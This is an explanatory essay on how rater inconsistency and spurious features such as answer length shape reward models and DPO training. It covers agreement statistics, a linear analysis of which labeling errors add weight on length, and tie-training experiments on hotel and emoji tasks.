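# Rater inconsistency and spurious features in preference data

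## How preference labels train a model, and how raters go wrong

Developers of chat assistants tune their language models partly on human judgments. A rater reads a prompt with two answers and marks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these marks and train the model to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters disagree with each other, contradict themselves and hurry, and the tuned models often produce long, heavily formatted or agreeable answers. Whether the raters' inconsistency and haste help cause this tendency depends on what kind of mistakes the raters make.

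Lambert's RLHF lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* compares two answers to the prompt "What is the capital of France?" One is "Paris." and the other adds a date and the Eiffel Tower. The rater in the example picks the longer one. Suppose the longer answer also complimented the question and offered further help, and five raters compared the pair. Three choose the long answer and two choose "Paris.", and the dataset records only those votes, not the reasons for them. Of the three, one likes some background with a fact, another saw no real difference and picked one anyway, and the third took length as a sign of care and stopped reading halfway. Of the two who chose "Paris.", one wanted only the fact, and the other meant to click on the long answer.

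### From labels to scores

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, the preferred answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$. To learn from such pairs, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every answer a score $r$ and makes the chance of preferring one answer a logistic function of the difference in score:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

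When two answers have equal scores, a rater has a 50% chance of choosing either one. A lead of one point raises the chance of choosing the higher-scoring answer to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Conversely, a three-to-two vote for the long answer about Paris implies that it leads by 0.41 points. The size of the majority determines the distance between two scores, so disagreement is not a fault under this model. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) accept this view of disagreement when a rater weighs real considerations differently from one occasion to the next. They object that models of this type cannot distinguish such a rater from one who has no preference, or from one whose choice changes with wording or presentation order.

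A reward model is a network, usually itself a language model with a new output layer, that learns these scores. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(r_\phi) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

which pushes the preferred answer's score above the other's. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, asked raters to rank four to nine answers per prompt. One ranking therefore yields between 6 and 36 pairs, and a single rater's habit can enter the data that many times over. A reinforcement learning stage then tunes the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

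Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the solution to that penalized problem. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the starting model, $\pi$ the tuned model and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Write $h(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for how far tuning has raised the log-probability of an answer. The best tuned model then satisfies

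$$r(x,y) = \beta\,h(y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the scores of two answers. What remains is a loss that needs only the language model and its starting point:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big)\big]$$

Each update gives more weight to pairs where the current model's ordering differs from the label. If the model already orders a pair correctly, a wrong label therefore changes the model more than a correct label would.

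### What makes a feature spurious

With either method, training can lower the loss by using any feature that distinguishes preferred answers from rejected ones. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) divides these features into core features, on which the preference really depends, and spurious ones. A spurious feature may predict the label in the training data but stop predicting it once people use the model. In an example from *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a blog post on related work, a small Llama model learns to choose between hotels from data in which good ratings happen to correlate with certain street numbers. The street number is a spurious feature because travelers don't care about it.

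Length is a harder case. In *A Long Way To Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found that the longer answer wins 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of the pairs in three datasets. Only the 55.7% comes from people hired to compare answers. The other two datasets take their labels from upvotes on a question site and from an automatic procedure. The researchers warn that raters may legitimately prefer longer and more informative answers. For example, a reply about contesting a parking fine probably should be longer than "write to the council." A preference for length is therefore spurious only to the extent that it remains after accounting for quality.

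If two answers are equally good (a tie) and the longer one still wins well over half the time, quality cannot explain the excess. But someone first has to establish that the answers are equally good. For open-ended questions, that takes either a better judge than the raters under study or a pair that researchers built to differ only in length.

### Four sources of inconsistency

Slips are labels that the rater would take back, caused by a misread prompt, a wrong click or a lapse of attention. They are random label errors, meaning their direction is unrelated to any feature of the answers. Slips lower both agreement between raters and a rater's agreement with their own earlier choices. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the researchers agreed with each other about 73% of the time on one sample, but about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. Some of that gain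 must come from raters noticing their slips, and some may come from colleagues persuading each other.

Indecision on close pairs also lowers both kinds of agreement. The same researchers agreed about 80% of the time on the easiest comparisons, between a model's summary and a human one, and about 65% on the hardest, between two samples from the same tuned model. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of self-agreement, in which ten participants judged 75 comparisons again after three days and chose the same side in 68.0% of them. They did so in 73.9% of the comparisons where they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% of those where they had called it "slightly better". With so few comparisons, that gap could be due to chance, though it is in the expected direction.

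Forced choices hide indecision. Lambert describes an eight-point scale, used for early versions of Anthropic's Claude, that had no option for a tie, so a rater who saw no difference between two responses still had to favor one. If the rater chooses at random, the label adds random error, but if the rater chooses by length, the error is systematic. Visible cues such as length can therefore influence labels most when the two responses are close.

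Stable differences of taste lower agreement between raters without making each rater less consistent over time. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of the word "helpful", which one rater takes to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another actionable. The remedy is clearer instructions if raters interpret the criterion differently, and some way of representing several preferences if they value different things. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier research that treats such disagreement as a sign of ambiguity or differing values instead of measurement error. These labels are not mistakes, but a three-to-two vote does not show whether raters split because of taste or because someone slipped.

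Raters who rely on a cue make cue-following errors, which are wrong labels they give because they judged an answer by something visible instead of by its quality. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that raters often preferred answers containing web addresses that did not work. A link looks like evidence, and a rater has to click it to find out that it is dead. Anthropic had told its raters that lying isn't helpful, but did not expect them to do much fact-checking.

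If only some raters go by the cue, agreement falls on the pairs where the cue and quality favor different answers. If all of them do, they agree with each other and with themselves, so repeating the questions won't expose this shared bias. Low agreement can come from any of the four sources. High agreement is good evidence that slips are infrequent, but not that raters are free of a shared bias such as preferring longer answers.

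### How to measure agreement

Percent agreement is the share of comparisons on which two raters make the same choice. Its weakness is that raters can agree often just by guessing. Two raters choosing at random between two options agree half the time. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, well above the 25% expected from guessing among the four options they had.

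Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement one would expect from how often each rater uses each label,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two raters judge 100 pairs, each with a longer and a shorter answer:

| | Rater B picks longer | Rater B picks shorter | Total |
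|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A picks longer | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Rater A picks shorter | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 80 of the 100 pairs, so $p_o = 0.80$. Each picks the longer answer 80% of the time, so they would agree by chance at a rate of $p_e = 0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$. Kappa is then $0.12 / 0.32$, or about 0.38.

Datasets, however, usually record whether the rater chose answer A or answer B. If the order on the screen is random, each rater picks A about half the time, so $p_e$ drops to 0.50 and the same judgments give a kappa of 0.60. With these labels, the raters' shared preference for longer answers counts as agreement beyond chance. Neither kappa value measures whether the longer answers were better.

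Kappa can also drop sharply when nearly every label is the same. For one check in *PairPref* (2026), one annotator accepted all 200 items and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the items, but kappa was exactly 0, because agreeing on the common verdict doesn't show that they agree on the exceptions.

### Agreement rates in published datasets

Ouyang and colleagues report that the raters who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time, which is a kappa of about 0.45 if the two options are equally common. A separate group, which had not taken the screening test and produced no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. The raters in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* agreed 72% of the time.

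Anthropic's figure for its helpful-harmless data is lower, at about 63%, but it measures agreement between the company's researchers and its crowdworkers, on about 320 comparisons. Bai and colleagues suspect that this sample was unusually poor, though they had already left out ties and the weakest preferences, which should have raised agreement.

More recent work with better-qualified raters found similar levels of agreement. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 5,651 pairs of long research reports judged by three experts each, all with at least a master's degree. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.428 overall, ranging from 0.348 on the arts to 0.503 on law and regulation. The team deliberately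 made the pairs hard to judge by keeping only the two best reports for each query.

Lv and colleagues treat the 71.4% as a practical ceiling on the accuracy of any model trained on their labels. That seems too low, because they score models against the majority vote of three experts, which is more consistent than any one expert's label. If each expert independently chose the prevailing view 82.7% of the time, any two would agree on 71.4% of pairs, but a model that always predicted the prevailing view would match the majority vote 92% of the time.

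Much higher figures usually come partly from filtering. In NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2* (2024), kappa for helpfulness ratings rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the team removed untrusted annotators and kept the three closest ratings for each sample. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.890, also after keeping the three closest judgments and discarding samples on which even those were far apart. Both use a weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. These figures reflect the filtering as well as the raters, and the filtering does not remove a bias that all the raters share.

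Agreement between language models needs the same caution. *TaP* (2025) found that human annotators agreed on nearly 80% of 300 samples, while language models used as annotators agreed with each other on more than 90%. The models may be better judges, or they may share the same biases.

### The question in testable form

Write $\Delta q$ for the difference in quality between two answers and $\Delta s$ for the difference in a spurious feature such as length. In the simplest case the trained model scores the pair as

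$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = w_q\,\Delta q + w_s\,\Delta s$$

The ratio $w_s / w_q$ is the rate at which the model trades quality for length. If a point of quality is worth 2 and a hundred extra words are worth 0.5, then a hundred words of padding make up for losing a quarter point of quality. The ratio matters more than $w_s$ alone because some labeling errors shrink both weights together, while others raise one relative to the other.

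Large neural networks have no such weights to read off, so Moya and colleagues use ties that differ only in spurious features. Any difference in score between the two tied items comes from those features, so the average squared difference measures how much the model relies on them.

The comparison has to use the same prompts and answers throughout, because datasets with different raters usually differ in those too. Moya and colleagues argue that reliance on a spurious feature can come from the pairs themselves, for instance when longer answers in the training data also tend to be better. The test is therefore to change only the errors in the labels, train again, and see whether $w_s / w_q$ changes.

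## A linear model: which labeling errors put weight on length

In a simple enough model, algebra can replace retraining. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) worked out which weights DPO learns in a log-linear model, where the log-probability of an answer is a weighted sum of fixed features plus a constant for each prompt. Two features, quality and length, are enough here.

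Let $\Delta\phi = (\Delta q, \Delta s)$ be the winner's features minus the loser's, and let $w = (w_q, w_s)$ be the change tuning makes to the starting model's weights. The DPO loss on one pair is then $-\log\sigma(\beta\, w^\top \Delta\phi)$, which is the ordinary logistic regression loss on feature differences.

Logistic regression usually has no solution in closed form. Close to the starting model, however, the score differences are small and the logistic curve is nearly a straight line, $\sigma(z) \approx \tfrac12 + \tfrac z4$. With that approximation the gradient of the average loss is

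$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mu + \frac{\beta^2}{4}\,\Sigma\, w, \qquad \mu = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi], \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top]$$

The first term pushes the weights toward whatever winners have more of. The second pushes back, and grows as the weights grow. They balance at

$$w = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\Sigma^{-1}\mu$$

The vector $\mu$ holds the winner's average lead in quality and in length. The matrix $\Sigma$ has the average squared differences on its diagonal and the average product of the quality and length differences off the diagonal. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ corrects for how widely each feature varies and how strongly the two are correlated. The formula depends only on these averages, so it doesn't require raters to follow the Bradley-Terry model. A linear reward model trained on the same pairs gives the same result with $\beta = 1$.

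The straight line stays within 0.02 of the logistic curve while the scaled score difference is between −1 and 1, and within 0.12 up to ±2. Beyond that, the formula underestimates the weights. Moya and colleagues correct for this by multiplying all the weights by the same factor, which matched their simulation where the uncorrected formula was too low. The correction doesn't change the ratio $w_s/w_q$, which is the quantity of interest.

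### Two routes to a length weight

For two features the length weight is

$$w_s = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\Sigma_{qq}\,\mu_s - \Sigma_{qs}\,\mu_q}{\Sigma_{qq}\,\Sigma_{ss} - \Sigma_{qs}^2}$$

Moya and colleagues call the term with $\mu_s$ mean spurious bias. If winners are longer than losers on average, training raises the weight on length from the first update. The term with $\Sigma_{qs}$ is correlation leakage. If length differences correlate with quality differences, training assigns some of the credit for quality to length. They prove in their main theorem that when either term is present, the length weight is "generically" nonzero.

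The two terms have opposite signs, though. Suppose better answers tend to be longer, so that $\Sigma_{qs}$ is positive. Winners will then be longer on average even if raters care only about quality, and the leakage term subtracts from the mean bias. As long as winners are better on average, the length weight is positive exactly when

$$\frac{\mu_s}{\mu_q} > \frac{\Sigma_{qs}}{\Sigma_{qq}}$$

The right side is the extra length that usually comes with one more point of quality across all pairs. So length gains weight when winners are longer than their lead in quality would predict, and loses weight when they are shorter.

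$\mu$ and $\Sigma$ describe the source of the data, so collecting more pairs from the same source only estimates them more precisely. Moya and colleagues split the shortfall in a deployed model's performance into an estimation part and a shift part. The estimation part shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of pairs. The shift part remains, because it comes from the weights that training would reach with unlimited data. By this measure, the model's reliance on length does harm only if length stops correlating with preference after deployment.

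This was tested on a small neural network with 2,000 to 128,000 training pairs. When the relation between the spurious features and quality was reversed at test time, accuracy stayed near 25% regardless of the number of training pairs.

### What each kind of error does to the weights

Flipping a label swaps winner and loser, which turns $\Delta\phi$ into $-\Delta\phi$. The matrix $\Sigma$ does not change, because the two minus signs in the product cancel. If someone flips a random share $e$ of the labels, the average difference becomes

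$$(1-e)\,\mu - e\,\mu = (1-2e)\,\mu$$

All the weights therefore shrink by the same factor. With 20% of labels flipped, they drop to 60% of their former size, and the ratio of the length weight to the quality weight doesn't change. This is true whatever bias the labels already had and, in the linear approximation, throughout training.

Shrinking $\mu$ to 60% of its value has the same effect as making $\beta$ two thirds larger, so the tuned model stays closer to its starting point. A developer who then lowers $\beta$ to recover the lost quality also restores the lost weight on length.

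Cue-following errors change the direction of $\mu$. To see by how much, suppose that quality and length differences are independent standard normal variables, and drop the factor $2/\beta$. Then $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix and the weights simply equal $\mu$. A rater who always picks the better answer produces an average quality lead equal to the mean absolute value of a standard normal variable, $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$. Winners are no longer than losers on average, so the weights are (0.80, 0). The other cases follow in the same way:

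| How raters choose | Wrong labels | Two raters agree | Quality weight | Length weight | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the better answer | 0% | 100% | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% of labels flipped at random | 20% | 68% | 0.48 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% of labels go to the longer answer | 10% | 84% | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| The closest 20% of pairs go to the longer answer | 10% | 100% | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
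| A coin toss decides the closest 20% of pairs | 10% | 90% | 0.77 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% of raters always pick the longer answer, 20% the shorter | 20% | 68% | 0.48 | 0 | 0 |

When raters choose the longer answer regardless of quality, half of their labels are wrong, because the longer answer is also the better one half the time. If 10% of all labels are wrong for this reason, then 20% were chosen by length, and the model puts a quarter as much weight on length as on quality, whereas if 20% of labels are wrong at random, it puts no weight on length.

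The agreement column does not predict the length weight. Raters who all settle close pairs by length agree perfectly, yet the model still puts weight on length. If they tossed a coin on those pairs, they would make as many mistakes and agree less often, but the length weight would disappear. When a rater has to choose between two answers that seem equally good, an inconsistent choice is therefore better than a consistent choice by length. But a hurried rater has a reason to go by length, because judging it requires no reading.

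The length weight is 0.16 whether the habit affects 20% of labels at random or the 20% on the closest pairs. Restricting the habit to the closest pairs raises the quality weight from 0.64 to 0.77, because mistakes on those pairs sacrifice little quality.

When some raters always pick the longer answer and equally many always pick the shorter one, the results match those for random flips in every column. Asking the same raters again would distinguish the two cases, but a model trained on everyone's labels has the same length weight in both because the opposite habits cancel. These habits affect the length weight only when one is more common than the other.

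Collecting several labels for each pair helps in one of the two cases that put weight on length. If three raters each go by length 20% of the time, independently of one another, their majority vote is wrong on 10.4% of the pairs where the longer answer is worse, compared with 20% for a single rater. The weights improve from (0.64, 0.16) to (0.71, 0.08). But if all raters settle the closest pairs by length, they make the same errors, and a majority vote does not remove them. Adding new pairs with one label each does not change $\mu$ in either case.

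These figures are best read as relative sizes, because the score differences they imply are too large for the linear approximation. If raters never erred, exact DPO would keep increasing the quality weight without limit.

### Careful raters and long answers

Independent quality and length are a convenient assumption, but better answers are often longer. The theorem's word "generically" matters here. Suppose raters follow the Bradley-Terry model on quality alone, with sensitivity $k$, and the quality feature is fully visible to the model. Take a pair in random order with differences $D_q$ and $D_s$, and count a win for the first answer as +1 and a loss as −1. When differences are small, the expected result is $kD_q/2$, so

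$$\mu_q = \tfrac{k}{2}\,\Sigma_{qq}, \qquad \mu_s = \tfrac{k}{2}\,\Sigma_{qs}$$

Putting these into the numerator of the length weight gives a constant times $(\Sigma_{qq}\Sigma_{qs} - \Sigma_{qs}\Sigma_{qq}) = 0$, so mean bias and leakage cancel. The result also holds without the approximation, because when labels follow a logistic model, logistic regression with enough data recovers the true weights, and the true weight of length is zero.

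Careful raters produce exact cancellation every time. Moya and colleagues acknowledge in their proof that such cancellation is possible, but set it aside because almost no randomly chosen combination of $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ would produce it. That is mathematically correct, but the combination that results from careful rating is not random. It is also the case their own assumptions describe, since they assume that spurious features have no effect on human preferences.

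Suppose the differences in quality and length are still standard normal but have a correlation of 0.5. Raters who always pick the better answer now pick the longer one in two thirds of pairs, more often than in any of the three datasets Singhal and colleagues examined. The average leads are $\mu = (0.80, 0.40)$, so the mean bias is large, but the weights are still (0.80, 0). In the table's two cases with a length weight, the longer answer wins only 60% of the time. How often the longer answer wins therefore does not determine whether a model will learn to value length for its own sake.

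Length gains weight only if it carries information about the label beyond the model's measure of quality. This happens when raters go by length, and also when the model measures quality poorly. Suppose the quality difference reaches the model with added noise as large as the difference itself, and nothing else in the example changes. The raters still never err and length still has a correlation of 0.5 with quality, but the weights are now about 0.34 on quality and 0.23 on length, because length provides a second, independent hint about quality. Random flips would shrink both weights and leave their ratio at about two thirds.

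Label errors are thus one of several causes of a length weight. The ratio in this example is larger than any in the table. A subtle proof or a factual claim may be hard for a small reward model to check, and in such cases even perfect labels could lead it to put weight on length.

### Where the simulations get their spurious weight

The experiments in the paper create the extra information in several ways, and it makes a difference which one lies behind a result.

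In the basic linear simulation, the raters reward the spurious features directly, because their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model on all the features. This is cue-following by construction, and the trained weights reflect the raters' preferences. In another simulation, which has no raters, Moya and colleagues set the mean bias themselves by drawing the feature differences from a normal distribution whose mean they choose.

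They also ran the case where the spurious weights should cancel, with correlated features and raters who use only quality. The weights rose above the formula's predictions, then drifted down, but were still too high after 15,000 updates. The researchers attribute the mismatch to score differences that had grown too large for the approximation. The downward drift would be expected if the weights were heading to zero, with some remainder from unfinished training and the limited sample.

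One result is harder to explain. In a simulation of deployment under a reversed cue, the labels again depend only on quality features, which have a correlation of 0.75 with the spurious ones. Accuracy after the reversal levels off just below chance, which would require heavy reliance on the spurious features, though by the argument above there should be almost none. This simulation capped the total size of the weights, which can push some weight onto correlated features and might explain part of the reliance, but the paper does not explain the rest.

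A small reward-model simulation uses only three kinds of comparison. In one kind, a quality feature and the spurious feature always differ together, and in the other two neither differs. No amount of such data can separate the two features' effects, so the split of weight between them depends on the training procedure. The theorem excludes this case by requiring $\Sigma$ to be invertible.

The neural network experiments rely on noisy quality. A hidden variable determines which item is better, and the network receives only noisy signals of it, mixed with spurious features that track the same variable. In the language-model version in *Selective Tie Learning*, the October 2026 follow-up, Moya and colleagues give each hotel a quality score that includes a random component missing from its description. Fields such as building age and lobby size track the full score, so they contain information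 about quality that price, distance and star rating lack.

None of the noisy-quality experiments includes a rater who is swayed by a cue. They are evidence that a model can put weight on a spurious feature without such raters, but they don't show how much such raters add to that weight in real data.

### What the linear model leaves out

In a finite dataset, winners will be slightly longer or shorter than losers on average by chance. With $n$ pairs and the unit variances of the example, this typically shifts the length weight by about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.03 for 1,000 pairs. Random flips do not reduce this shift, but they do reduce the quality weight, so the ratio of length weight to quality weight rises. For 1,000 pairs, the typical ratio due to chance is 0.04 with careful raters, 0.07 with 20% of labels flipped, and 0.20 with 40% flipped.

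A chance error of this kind is as likely to put negative weight on length as positive, so it cannot explain why so many models prefer long answers. But a language model can pick up many irrelevant features, and the chance errors add up across them. The estimation part of the bound in Moya and colleagues therefore grows with the number of features. It shrinks with the number of pairs, so more data does help against this source of error.

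Training also rarely runs until the weights converge. The first update is proportional to $\mu$, and $\Sigma$ affects only later updates. In the example with a correlation of 0.5 and careful raters, length starts with half the weight of quality and falls to zero only with further training. Developers who stop after one pass over the data may keep some of that length weight.

Random errors cannot raise the ratio in the linear model, but they might in a neural network. The linear model is given its features, whereas a network has to learn them. Earlier theoretical work that Moya and colleagues cite finds that gradient descent fits easy features first and can neglect harder ones as a result. Length is a very easy feature, so random errors could raise the ratio if they slow the learning of quality more than the learning of length. Only experiments that train real models on flipped labels can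 settle this.

### Random labels on equally good answers

Random labels on the right pairs can also be a remedy. Moya and colleagues propose "tie training", in which a developer takes two equally good answers that differ in a spurious feature, labels one the winner by coin toss, and adds the pair to the ordinary training data. DPO stays the same.

On such a pair the quality difference is zero, and the coin toss makes the average length difference zero as well. Ties therefore add nothing to the direction of $\mu$. They do add to $\Sigma$, but only in the entry for length. If a share $t$ of the training data consists of ties whose length differences have variance $v$, and the ordinary pairs are as in the worked example, the quality weight stays the same and the length weight shrinks by the factor

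$$\frac{1-t}{(1-t) + t\,v}$$

If half the data are such ties and $v = 1$, the weights change from (0.64, 0.16) to (0.64, 0.08). With $v = 5$, the value used in the paper's linear simulations, the length weight would drop to about 0.03. The reductions measured in those simulations followed the formula.

Randomly labeled ties reduce the weight on length. A label that contradicts the model's ordering moves the weights more than one that confirms it, so over many random labels the two answers' scores move, on average, toward equality. Since the answers do not differ in quality, the model can only reach equal scores by giving less weight to length.

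Ties also reduce the weight on length when that weight comes from poorly visible quality instead of biased raters. In the example with noisy quality, making half the data ties with equal visible quality and unit variance in length lowers the weight on length from 0.23 to 0.11 and raises the weight on quality from 0.34 to 0.37. The model then loses some accuracy on ordinary pairs, because length was a useful hint there.

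With several correlated features, the proof of shrinkage needs an extra condition that rules out badly designed ties. The ties need not be exact. In another linear simulation, Moya and colleagues let the tied answers differ slightly in quality, with a variance of 0.1 compared with 5 for the spurious features, and spurious reliance still fell sharply. But the winner of each tie must be chosen at random. If the same side always wins, the ties introduce a bias of their own, as happens when raters resolve ties by length.

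### Tests on hotels and emojis

The main language-model test in the first paper is the hotel task. Moya and colleagues tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, on 5,000 pairs of hotel descriptions. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. Seven other details, among them the street number, the building's age and the number of employees, followed quality almost perfectly in training. The researchers then tested the model with that relation intact, removed and reversed:

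| Training data | Relation intact | Relation removed | Relation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With 30% ties, little deliberate contrast | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| With 30% ties, maximum contrast | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

High-contrast ties, in which one hotel had the best possible spurious details and the other the worst, raised accuracy under reversal by more than 22 points without lowering accuracy on ordinary pairs. In a separate series of runs that varied the share of ties, making 10% of the data ties added 11.4 points, about half the gain from making 50% of the data ties.

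The model trained on high-contrast ties did better with the relation reversed than with it removed. A small remaining weight on the details would explain this. When the relation is reversed, the details count against the better hotel in proportion to its lead, so a small weight narrows the lead but leaves that hotel ahead. The details are random when the relation is removed, so they can put the worse hotel ahead in any close pair.

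A tie does not change the model's weights if the model already scores the two answers equally. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues rank candidate ties by how differently a previously trained model scores the two answers, and keep those with the largest differences. This only requires running the model over the answers, not knowing which features are spurious. Under their assumptions about how the ties vary, no other ranking by these score differences does better on average.

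They tried it on a redesigned hotel task and on an emoji task, again with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and 5,000 ordinary pairs. For the emoji task, they took pairs of a safe and an unsafe reply, always labeled the safe one as preferred, and inserted small blue diamonds into the text. The safe reply usually received more diamonds in training and fewer in the reversed test. To make a tie, they paired a safe reply that had diamonds with a copy that had none.

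On hotels, accuracy under reversal was 30.5% without ties, 74.6% with 500 ties chosen at random, and 92.1% with 500 ties selected from a pool of 2,000. On emojis, it was 59.3% with random ties and 68.4% with selected ones. Accuracy under reversal could also rise because the model had learned to prefer the opposite cue, so the researchers ran a test in which the cue carried no information. Accuracy in that test was also higher with selected ties than with random ones, at 92.9% against 85.7% on hotels and 81.3% against 77.5% on emojis. These are averages over three runs. A single run with Qwen3-4B, a larger model from another developer, gave results in the same direction.

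In the emoji task, however, training on the full pool of ties lowered accuracy on ordinary pairs from 96.1% to 92.6%. A drop is expected when a model stops using a cue that had helped it.

The method also worked less well as a repair. When the researchers continued training the already tuned hotel model on ordinary pairs and the full pool of ties, accuracy under reversal rose to 80.2%, compared with 95.3% when they started again from the base model. The average squared score difference between tied answers, their direct measure of reliance on the cue, rose from 27.4 to 32.8 in the repaired model but fell to 0.5 with a fresh start. The repaired model's higher accuracy therefore does not prove that it had stopped using the cue.

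### Where ties could come from

In all of these constructed tasks, the researchers knew the spurious feature and could change it. Moya and colleagues call constructing ties systematically at scale an open problem. For a known cue such as length, a developer could pad or trim an answer and check that the content stays the same. Similar edits could cover several suspected cues at once, such as tone and formatting, but not cues nobody has thought of.

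RRM, a method for training reward models that Liu and colleagues proposed in 2025, doesn't require anyone to name the cue. As Moya and colleagues describe it, RRM takes two answers written for other prompts and gives them a soft label that marks them as tied for the current prompt, rather than picking a winner at random. Neither answer deserves to win because both miss the question, but they will usually differ in length, tone and much else.

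The linear analysis does not cover these pairs, because two answers to different questions usually differ in features that matter for quality, such as accuracy or clear writing. In the worked example, if half the data were ties that varied as much in quality as in length, the weights would fall from (0.64, 0.16) to (0.32, 0.08), and their ratio would remain 0.25. Flipping a quarter of the labels at random would have the same effect. In this model, RRM's pairs help against length only to the extent that they vary more in length than in quality. The experiments described here do not compare them with edited ties.

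Asking raters which pairs are equally good has a different weakness, which is that their ties can contain the same bias as their preferences. Suppose that raters unknowingly add a quarter of a point of quality for every unit of length. When they call two answers equal, the longer one is worse by a quarter of the difference in length. A model with the weights (0.64, 0.16) already gives those two answers the same score, because $-0.25 \times 0.64 + 0.16 = 0$, so training on such ties doesn't change it. The ties have to come from edits that don't change quality, or from people who judge more carefully than the original raters did. If the hotel results carry over, those people would need to supply only about a tenth of the data to achieve half the benefit.

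## Raters who save effort: summaries and reading tests

A hurried rater can make random mistakes or judge by length. In the linear model, only judging by length raises the weight on length relative to quality. One reason to expect the same rater to do both is that someone who has only skimmed two answers is unsure which is better and has little besides length to judge by.

### A rater who infers quality from length

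A small calculation illustrates the point. Its numbers are invented and describe no real group of raters.

Suppose again that the differences in quality and length between two answers, $\Delta q$ and $\Delta s$, are standard normal variables, now with correlation $r$. The rater doesn't see $\Delta q$ itself. Reading gives an impression $p = \Delta q + e$, where the error $e$ has variance $v$ and is independent of everything else. The less carefully the rater reads, the larger $v$ is. The rater also knows from experience that longer answers tend to be better. The best guess of the quality difference, meaning the one with the smallest expected squared error, is then

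$$\hat{q} = \frac{(1-r^2)\,p + r v\,\Delta s}{1 - r^2 + v}$$

Relative to perceived quality, the rater therefore gives length a weight of

$$\frac{r v}{1-r^2}$$

With $r = 0.3$, this is 0.03 for a careful reader with $v = 0.1$, and 0.33 for a careless one with $v = 1$, whose errors are as large as the quality differences themselves. The table adds what happens when each rater picks the answer with the higher estimate, and includes a careless rater who ignores length:

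| Rater | Weight on length relative to quality | Wrong labels | Two such raters agree | Longer answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees quality perfectly | 0 | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Careful, $v = 0.1$ | 0.03 | 10% | 86% | 60% |
| Careless, $v = 1$ | 0.33 | 24% | 69% | 64% |
| Careless, but ignores length | 0 | 25% | 67% | 57% |

Disagreement and reliance on length both grow with $v$, so they share a cause, although the careless raters who ignore length disagree the most.

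It makes sense for a rater to use length, since this raises the share of correct labels, though only slightly, from 75.0% to 75.8%. But a model that measures quality well will learn from those labels the same ratio of weights as the rater, with length weighted a third as heavily as quality. A developer who picked raters by their accuracy, or by their agreement with each other, would still prefer the ones who use length.

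Real raters will depart from this in several ways. They may overestimate how good a guide length is. Two raters may also make the same error, for instance when neither can check a confident false claim. In that case $v$ is large but they still agree. The effect of length can also vary with the size of the gap between responses. *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese-language reward models, reports that human raters tended slightly to favor the longer response when the gap in length was moderate and the shorter one when the gap was very large.

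### Involved and uninvolved readers

The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo studied a similar inference in an experiment published in 1984. People read either three or nine arguments for making graduating students take a comprehensive exam. The arguments were strong or weak, and the readers had either a high or a low personal stake in the issue. According to a summary by the Rotman School of Management, nine arguments persuaded uninvolved readers more than three did, whether the arguments were strong or weak. Involved readers were more persuaded by nine arguments than by three only when the arguments were strong, and were less persuaded by nine when they were weak.

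Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, suggest that if strong messages are usually longer and more detailed, people could acquire such a habit by learning the rule that length implies strength. That rule is the correlation $r$ in the calculation above.

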